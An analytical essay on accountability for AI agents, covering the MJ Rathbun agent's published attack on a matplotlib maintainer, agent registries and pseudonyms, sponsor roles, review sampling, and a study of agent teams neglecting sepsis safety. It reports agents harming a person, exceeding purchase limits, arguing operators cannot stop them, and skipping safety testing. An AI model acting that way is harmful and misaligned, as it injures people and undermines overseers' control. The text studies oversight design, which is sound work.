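Nguyen and colleagues argue that some arrangements of people, software and institutions contain no one who could be held accountable. They call this "constitutive" unaccountability because the arrangement itself rules accountability out, and they argue that no amount of effort can change this while the arrangement lasts. Most research instead treats failures of accountability as obstacles that better standards or audits could remove.

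In the matplotlib case, the agent was the only actor anyone could see, and it looked like a person. OpenClaw's default instructions encourage this with the line "You're becoming someone." About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent. They appeared mainly in discussions that linked directly to the agent's blog, where readers had not seen his side.

If GitHub had required a verified person behind every automated account and forwarded complaints to that person, Shambaugh could have reached the operator on the day of the attack. He could have asked why the agent was free to publish articles about people without review. The operator would still not have known why the agent attacked Shambaugh, but could have explained its instructions and the lack of supervision.

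Nguyen and colleagues could reply that the new rule would have changed the arrangement, so their claim about the old one still stands. They place the conditions on a continuum. Some need only existing measures, such as a clear allocation of duties, but most would need new rules or incentives. Accountability is strictly impossible only if the one expected to bear it is something like an AI system.

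This reply saves the claim but makes it less striking. If every rule that produces an answerable person counts as a new arrangement, no identity rule could refute the claim. Besides, the operator could have answered from the first day, but outsiders had no way to find the operator. That is a more ordinary problem than having no one who could answer.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the score of 17. One question is whether the AI system has the characteristics of a natural person, and another is whether it can understand or experience consequences. Any current agent would fail both, including Mara's buyer-7, even though her company is easy to find. Nguyen and colleagues applied the questions to only one system, and they acknowledge that its high autonomy may partly explain the result.

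At least one of the 17 is doubtful. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the person formally responsible had no authority to intervene, partly because OpenClaw has no central off switch. The agent posted a similar argument on GitHub, that an operator can do little to an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. But the operator could have switched off the virtual machine. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account then went quiet.

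A verified name would have solved only part of the problem. OpenClaw's licence disclaims liability, and the agent would still have published its attack before anyone could stop it.

### How a complaint would reach a person

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes an identifier for each running instance of an AI system, like the registration of an individual aircraft. Anyone dealing with the system could use the identifier to look up information such as whom to contact. Under this scheme, Shambaugh would have copied the identifier from the agent's article and written to the contact. But the operator of an OpenClaw agent is also its deployer, and could have entered a throwaway email address or somebody else's name, so the identifier's reliability would depend on who checked that information.

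A public register would give that job to an official body. Each agent would have an entry naming its owner, and the body could suspend the entry if the owner ignored a complaint. Websites would also have to turn away unregistered agents, or careless operators would not register. Shambaugh wants platforms to have such duties. That might have worked in his case, because GitHub hosted both the agent's account and its blog.

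An agent that can pass for a person can easily evade a register of agents. MJ Rathbun's profiles looked human enough to mislead many readers, so a website might never have asked for a registration. To prevent this, websites would have to verify their human users too, and millions of people would lose their anonymity so that a few agents could be caught. People also pose as bots, and Shambaugh cites a Tsinghua University estimate that such people produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook.

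Smaller communities can manage without a register because they already know their members. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* supposes that if agents started writing for the magazine or sitting exams on behalf of actuaries, the profession would soon identify and discipline whoever created them. Matplotlib, by contrast, accepts contributions from strangers, so its maintainers have no membership list to consult.

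A credential could tie an agent's identity to its owner's, as in the scheme by Ni and Liu. The issuer would verify the owner once by checking a passport or company registration. A website with a complaint would send the issuer the credential, and the issuer would contact the owner. Arbel and colleagues compare the general task of tying an agent's actions to a person with the "Know Your Customer" rules that require banks to establish who is behind a transaction.

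The credential can still lead to the wrong person. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that researchers at the security company Wiz found a misconfigured Moltbook database that exposed 1.5 million API tokens. If a thief used one to post abuse, the complaint would go to the token's owner. Binding the credential to a private key makes theft harder, but it doesn't stop an owner from lending out the key.

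A nominal owner, someone who is on record but does not control the agent, could defeat any of these schemes. An operator could pay a student £50 to pass the identity check and then run the agent without telling him what it does. A complaint would reach the student, who could truthfully say he knew nothing. The law could discourage this by holding the registered owner answerable unless he said who was in control. Similarly, when a camera catches a car speeding in Britain, the registered keeper must tell the police who was driving. The student would then have a reason to ask what he was signing up for. But if the operator had given him a false name, the agent could be traced only to the student.

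### Should the agent itself be a legal party?

Arbel and colleagues think that finding the owner solves only half the problem. Their paper, *How to Count AIs*, opens with a story set in 2030. A man accepts his AI model's offer to speed up his internet connection. The model makes 17 copies of itself, which bring in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the one that approved the connection.

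Arbel and colleagues call the link between an AI's action and a human principal "thin" identity. In the story, that link would lead investigators to the man, who barely knew what had happened. "Thick" identity means dividing the AI systems into separate actors that last over time and have coherent goals. Without thick identity, a court that wanted to penalise the software, for instance by taking money it controlled, could not tell whether it faced one actor or eighteen, and might penalise the wrong one.

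It would also be hard to say whether MJ Rathbun was one agent or several. It had one account name, but it ran on several models from different companies and followed a file of instructions that could change overnight. If one model wrote the attack and another wrote the apology, it is not obvious that the same agent did both. But Shambaugh did not need to settle this, because he could ask the operator about both.

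Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Here is how it would work if Mara's company put its purchasing into one:

1. The law requires the A-corp to have identifiable human owners.
2. The A-corp receives a digital certificate of its own, which the owners give to an AI system that acts as manager.
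3. The manager passes limited permissions to other agents, such as permission to buy paper.
4. Each order carries the certificate. Without it, the order has no legal effect on the A-corp.
5. A supplier with a complaint uses the certificate to find the A-corp. The supplier can sue it, and can trace its owners, who may be responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

The A-corp is also meant to solve the counting problem. AI systems need money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, and an A-corp would hold both. Its manager would therefore have a reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals, since other systems could waste the money or get the A-corp sued. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of resources and disappear. Arbel and colleagues expect those that survive to behave like single actors that avoid breaking the law because paying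 damages would set back their goals.

Nguyen and colleagues would object that a penalty cannot work on software that cannot understand or feel it. Arbel and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that deterrence requires only goals that a penalty can obstruct, not consciousness. MJ Rathbun's behavior doesn't settle the matter. The agent published an apology and kept submitting code to other projects, but nobody had taken any resources away from it.

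The A-corp is better suited to contracts than to published attacks. A supplier can refuse an order that has no certificate, but an agent needs no certificate to publish an article. Shambaugh would have had no A-corp to sue, because the article attacking him would have been uncertified. Arbel and colleagues argue that voluntary adoption would not be enough, and they consider legal mandates. Even under a mandate, an operator who already has a computer and a downloaded model could run an agent without the resources of an A-corp.

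A nominal owner could also defeat it by lending his name to an A-corp that holds almost nothing. The A-corp would have little to lose, so it would have little incentive to behave, and a successful claimant could collect little. Even a rich A-corp might pay Shambaugh damages without any person explaining the attack to him, so the law would need to give its owners a duty to answer as well as a possible duty to pay.

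### Who needs to know the name?

Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but didn't publish them, because he thought a witch hunt would do no good. A public register would have identified the operator whatever he decided. It could also give similar agents personal information to use in attacks, since MJ Rathbun built its attack partly from what it found about Shambaugh online. He considers himself unusually well prepared, in part because he had already removed his personal details from data brokers' files.

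Most people who use agents have done nothing they need to explain. Flanagan mentions people who need help with websites because of a disability, or who are looking for affordable housing, managing a medical condition or working out whether they can afford to retire. An agent might visit a clinic's website, a letting agency and a pension calculator for the same person in one evening. If it gave all three the same owner identifier, anyone who combined their records could learn a lot about that person's health and finances, even if each site had collected very little.

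Flanagan points out that a service can verify that an agent is authorized to take an action without learning who authorized it. A hotel taking a prepaid booking, for example, needs to know only that the payment is good and that the agent may make the booking. Flanagan also notes a commercial motive for identifying agents. An agent that compares prices and buys the cheapest room never sees the hotel's advertisements or its offer of an upgrade. A hotel that required identification for safety could also use it to turn such agents away.

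There are three main ways to handle the name:

| | Per-service pseudonym | Name disclosed only on lawful demand | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a service sees | A code that is different at every service | A code, and proof that the issuer knows the owner | The owner's name |
| Can services link their records? | Not through the codes | Not through the codes, but the issuer can | Yes |
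| What can someone like Shambaugh do? | Ask the service to block the agent | Ask a court or regulator to obtain the name | Contact the owner directly |
| Main weakness | He has nobody to question | It takes time and money, and the issuer's records are a target | It exposes people who have harmed no one |

A pseudonym can come from the same kind of hash function that protects a log. The agent's software combines a secret with the name of the service and hashes the result:

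```
code for the clinic  = H(secret, "clinic")
code for the airline = H(secret, "airline")
```

The clinic gets the same code at every visit, so it can recognise a returning patient's agent or block one that misbehaves. The airline gets a different code, and neither can work out the other's. But a card number or home address would link the two records anyway, so the scheme protects people best when the agent has little reason to give either. Blocking also fails if the owner can make up a new secret, which an issuer can prevent by allowing only one for each person.

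Disclosure on lawful demand adds a sealed record of who holds which code. English courts can already order a third party mixed up in wrongdoing to identify the wrongdoer. But going to court would be expensive for a volunteer like Shambaugh, and the attack spread within days. The operator might also have been in another country. The sealed records would be valuable to thieves and to governments that want to identify their critics, and services can be careless with such data. The Moltbook database, for example, also exposed 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents.

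The issuer could reduce this drawback by forwarding a complaint to the owner and giving the owner, say, three days to reply. The owner could reply under the pseudonym, and the issuer would confirm that the reply came from the registered owner. If the owner did not reply, or if the harm was serious, Shambaugh could go to court for the name. He arranged an informal version of this pseudonymous exchange when he let the operator write anonymously. He got reasons but could not check them, and the operator faced no consequences beyond criticism of an anonymous account. In the terms used for Mara's case, an anonymous operator can be partly answerable, but making him accountable usually requires finding out who he is.

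How traceable an agent should be depends on the harm it could do to strangers. A pseudonym is enough for an agent that compares prices or makes small prepaid purchases, because blocking it or refusing a refund settles most disputes. An agent that publishes claims about people, borrows money or changes other people's systems should have an owner a court can identify.

Full disclosure makes most sense for organisations, which have a weaker claim to privacy than individuals. Mara's agent could tell suppliers her company's name without telling them hers. A rival supplier would know which company to complain to, and the company could identify Mara from its own records.

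No rule will catch every operator who runs a downloaded model at home and opens accounts under a false name. Even an operator who is found may not be able to explain what the agent did. If Shambaugh had learned the operator's name within an hour, he would still have been questioning someone who had not read the article before the agent published it and didn't know when the agent's instructions had changed.

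## How can an organisation ensure that someone is able to answer?

An organisation can avoid ending up like MJ Rathbun's operator by assigning each agent a sponsor before it starts work and giving the sponsor the information and authority to answer for the agent.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives detailed advice on how to prepare. It is guidance, not law, and starts from the position that organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do.

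### Naming a sponsor

IMDA wants each agent's identity to be linked to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. This doesn't guarantee that someone can answer for the agent, because a supervising agent can't be answerable and a department still has to choose someone to speak for it. Microsoft's service for managing agents' identities, Entra Agent ID, is stricter and requires every agent identity to have at least one sponsor. A separate "owner" can handle technical matters such as credentials and settings.

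But Microsoft also accepts some groups as sponsors and allows up to 100 sponsors for one agent. If a whole department sponsored buyer-7, the auditor would face the problem of many hands again. If someone creates an agent through an application without choosing a sponsor, that person automatically becomes the sponsor. A company could therefore have a sponsor listed for every agent, some of whom might not know they have the role. It should ask each sponsor to accept the role, and name a deputy for when she is away.

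The company could appoint Ruth to answer for buyer-7, because she heads the purchasing department and can overrule both Mara, who gives the agent instructions, and the colleague who configured the check on orders. Mara has no say over that check. IMDA describes a similar division of work at PwC Singapore, which uses agents to draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" decides whether the task suits the agents and remains accountable for their responsible use. A technical team maintains the prompts and handles changes to the model, and the people who use the drafts check them.

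### Recording the agent's purpose and limits

Ruth next writes down what buyer-7 is for and what it may not do. Its purpose is to reorder office supplies from approved suppliers. The limits are harder to write because the policy on competing quotes doesn't say how far apart two orders must be to count as separate purchases. A human buyer would use common sense, but an automatic check needs a number, so Ruth might decide that all orders for the same item within 30 days count as one purchase.

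Someone then has to build that limit into the purchasing system. IMDA prefers limits enforced by the surrounding system over instructions in a prompt, which an agent may bypass or "forget". One of its examples is Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company whose agent runs the monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets a ceiling for the whole bank transfer, and secure hardware blocks any action outside the terms. A similar ceiling on paper purchases would have stopped buyer-7's third order.

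The record should also state what would prompt Ruth to review the arrangement. IMDA suggests triggers such as a new model, a changed tool or a shift in the business. Without them, she could end up answering for an agent that works quite differently from the one she agreed to sponsor.

### Giving the sponsor power to stop it

A sponsor who notices a problem should be able to stop the agent without waiting for a meeting. Microsoft lets sponsors disable an agent themselves. According to *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026), this blocks users from reaching the agent and prevents it from getting new tokens. A token it already holds may still work until it expires, so Ruth would also need to know how to cancel an order in progress.

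Ruth could not switch the agent back on. *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows that in September Microsoft removed "enabling" from the list of what sponsors can do. A sponsor who disables an agent by mistake must now ask an owner or administrator to restore it. The advantage is that a second person looks at the agent before it restarts. But a sponsor who expects a long wait may hesitate to stop it at all, so Ruth should find out beforehand who can restart buyer-7 and how her staff would buy paper in the meantime. IMDA warns that people can lose the skill to do a job by hand once agents have taken it over.

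Microsoft's sponsors also can't change an agent's settings. Ruth could stop buyer-7, but she would need its owner to correct it. The software doesn't give her the authority to insist on a correction, so that authority has to come from her position in the company.

### Deciding what to escalate

IMDA recommends human approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, and for any others that a user wants to approve. For buyer-7, an order that takes the 30-day total above £10,000 would be high-stakes, and a second order for the same item on the same day would be unusual. The purchasing system should apply these rules rather than the agent, since an agent that has lost track of the total can't report that it is too high. If nobody is available to approve an action, IMDA advises refusing it by default.

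The request should be short and make the risk clear. When Mara clicked "approve" at 10:35, the screen should have shown her that she was raising the limit for every later order too. Tencent's coding assistant, another of IMDA's examples, explains complicated commands in plain language before asking for approval, and permission to edit files lasts only for the current session. If Mara's approval had covered only the first order, buyer-7's limit would have gone back to £3,000, and the system would have rejected the second order for £4,800.

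### How much can one person review?

Suppose the company's agents start taking 1,200 actions a day. Ruth can't check them all, but she can check those that are escalated and a random sample.

| Method | Actions checked | Time for each | Time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 1,200 | 1 minute | 20 hours |
| Escalate 2% | 24 | 5 minutes | 2 hours |
| Check a random sample | 60 | 1 minute | 1 hour |

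Checking everything would take two and a half people working full-time, and a minute may be too short to find a subtle fault. Escalation and sampling together would take Ruth three hours a day.

The value of the sample depends on how common faults are. If a share *p* of the actions is faulty, the chance that a sample of 60 includes at least one faulty action is about:

```
1 - (1 - p)^60

p = 5%:    1 - 0.95^60  = about 95%
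p = 0.5%:  1 - 0.995^60 = about 26%
```

So the sample will very probably include a fault if 60 of the day's actions are faulty, but will usually miss them all if only six are. With six a day, if Ruth keeps sampling at the same rate, she has about a 95% chance of drawing at least one within ten days. By then, there will have been about 60 faulty actions. That delay may be acceptable for password resets, which are easy to undo, but not for large payments.

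These figures also assume that Ruth recognises every fault she sees. If she recognises only half of them, her chance of finding one on a day when 5% of orders are faulty falls from 95% to 78%. An automatic check on totals would find Mara's three orders every time. A random sample of 60 would include all three only about once in 8,400 attempts, and Ruth would then have to notice that they belonged together.

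The 2% escalation rate may be too low. Dayos, a company that automates office work, sorts its own IT requests by how serious an error would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An AI agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. If 30% of 1,200 daily actions each needed five minutes of approval, the approvals would take 30 hours a day. A company in that position has to hire more reviewers, let its agents do less, or accept that nobody is really reviewing the agents' actions.

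### Handing over the role

Agents can easily outlast their sponsors. When a sponsor changes jobs or leaves, Microsoft's system can automatically email her manager and any co-sponsors, and transfer her agents to the manager. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that without these steps, a departing sponsor's agents transfer silently.

A new sponsor may be unprepared even if everyone knows about the transfer. Ruth should give her successor the record of buyer-7's purpose and limits, and a list of the problems she has found. If nobody accepts the role by her last day, the company should disable the agent. The company also has to decide what happens to permissions granted by people who have since left. If Mara moved to another company, the safest choice would be to let the permissions she granted expire and have someone else grant new ones.

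A new sponsor can't explain what her predecessor was thinking. The company should therefore ask Ruth, while she still works there, to write down the reasons for her main decisions, such as why she chose 30 days.

### How the role becomes empty

A company can follow all these steps and still have a sponsor who can't answer, for example because she stops reading what she approves. NIST calls this "consent fatigue" and compares it to an attack in which someone with a stolen password floods the user with login requests until the user accepts one. A possible remedy is to have people approve a plan for the whole task instead of each step.

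IMDA suggests measuring how long reviewers take and how often they reject or change an action. If Ruth should spend five minutes on each request but usually answers in four seconds, she is probably not reading them. A low rejection rate is harder to interpret, because the agent may be right nearly every time. The company could check whether she is reviewing properly by occasionally sending her a test request that she should reject.

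A sponsor may also take the blame for things she could not control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator. One case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, and within two weeks a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank and were misled. Managers had also known about trouble with a clogged pipe for weeks and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

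Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but argues that looking only at those actions hides what the designers, managers and regulators did. Ruth could end up in the operators' position, because her name is beside buyer-7 even if someone else configured the faulty check. Even strict moral answerability assumes she had a chance to take precautions.

Other arrangements leave nobody who can respond to a complaint. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies calls these accountability sinks. Complaints go to people who can't change the decision and never reach those who can. Suppose a supplier complains about buyer-7 to a help desk, whose staff can only reply that the system made the choice. This is true, but the complaint goes no further. Davies argues that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it.

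A sponsor without authority can be both a crumple zone and part of an accountability sink. If Ruth receives every complaint about buyer-7 but the IT department ignores her requests to fix it, the complaints have no effect, and the company still blames her when an order goes wrong.

### Naming a safety lead among agents

A company might hope to reduce Ruth's work by having its agents check one another. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether teams of agents behave as safely as a single agent running on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They had instructions to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, so they had to choose how much safety to trade for savings.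 In the teams, a project-manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had discovered it. Across the five models, these three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term psychologists have used for bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help.

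Three measures did not reliably close the gap: having the agents review each other's work, telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety, and requiring agents to refer concerns to the project manager. Naming one of the coding agents as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked better. The share of sepsis cases caught was on average 26 percentage points higher than with an ordinary team, though results varied between models. Adding a written safety specification raised the improvement to 32 points.

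In a second task, agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. A safety lead alone made almost no difference on average, but the lead and the document together closed about two-thirds of the gap.

Mara's company could use this by having one agent check the day's total, with the power to hold back an order. The study is not evidence that naming one human sponsor makes a human team safer. No people took part, and an employee who ignores a problem may worry about a colleague, a patient or losing a job. The study also tested only Anthropic's models. The reason to name a human sponsor is simpler. An auditor needs to know whom to ask, and that person needs to have prepared.

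### Testing whether the sponsor can answer

A company can test whether a sponsor can answer for an agent by asking her about one of its past actions. Someone else picks the action at random and asks her for all five parts of an answer, starting with which agent acted and ending with whether it should have. She may consult records and colleagues, but she must give the answer herself, perhaps within one working day.

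The person running the test should sometimes pick actions from invoices or bank payments instead of the log, because sampling the log will miss any action that wasn't recorded. They should also ask what else the agent did around the same time, since the third £4,800 order looks harmless on its own.

The sponsor may answer "I don't know" when asked why the agent acted, but she must be able to say whether it should have, because that judgement is her job. The organisation can finish by asking what she would change and whether she could get it changed this week. If she can't, she lacks the authority the role needs.

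### Who answers for the £14,400?

Suppose Ruth was already buyer-7's sponsor on 1 December but had never set a limit on the total, and the test picks the third order. She can quickly confirm from the register and the log that buyer-7 placed the order under Mara's permission. The invoices show three deliveries of paper, costing £14,400 in all.

Ruth has the technical staff replay the situation to find out why the agent ordered again. If the replays suggest that the running total was missing from the agent's notes, she can report that as the probable cause, though she can't say why the agent's software left it out. She also checks the stock records and finds that enough paper was already on its way to allow time for quotes, so she concludes that the agent should not have placed the third order.

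| Part of the answer | Mara | Ruth, the sponsor | The company, as deployer | The developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | Nothing to add | Confirms that it was the agent she sponsors | Keeps the register and the agent's credentials | Says which version of the software was running |
| On whose authority? | Explains what she meant to permit | Explains why Mara could raise the limit with one click | Keeps the record of each permission | Nothing to add |
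| What did it do? | Says which orders she saw, and when | Gives the total and checks it against the invoices | Keeps the log and the payment records | Supplies any records held on its own servers |
| Why? | Explains why she delegated the task | Reports the likely cause and what remains unknown | Runs the replays | Explains why the notes left out the total |
| Should it have? | Defends her instructions and her approval | Makes the judgement and defends it | Accepts or corrects her judgement, and fixes the check | Says whether it knew of the fault and warned its customers |

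The company owes the auditor the full answer, and Ruth gives it on the company's behalf. She also has the most to explain about her own part, because she headed the department and sponsored the agent but never asked whether anything kept a total of its orders. The colleague who configured the check must explain to Ruth why he never read the policy on quotes.

Mara has less to explain than she seemed to at first, because she did mention company policy and the approval screen didn't show her the full effect of her click. But she lowered the limit less than an hour and a half after the third order. If she did so because she had seen the orders, she also has to explain why she didn't try to cancel the last one.

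The contract largely determines what the developer must explain about the missing total. IMDA advises deployers to set out each side's obligations in the contract and to ask suppliers for features such as logs of what an agent did. If a supplier can't offer them, the deployer can choose another product or give the agent less to do.

Ruth could give the rival suppliers the same account, but the company doesn't have to let her. It can at least make sure she sees the next case in time. With her 30-day limit in place, the third order would wait for her approval, and the request would show the £9,600 the agent had already spent.
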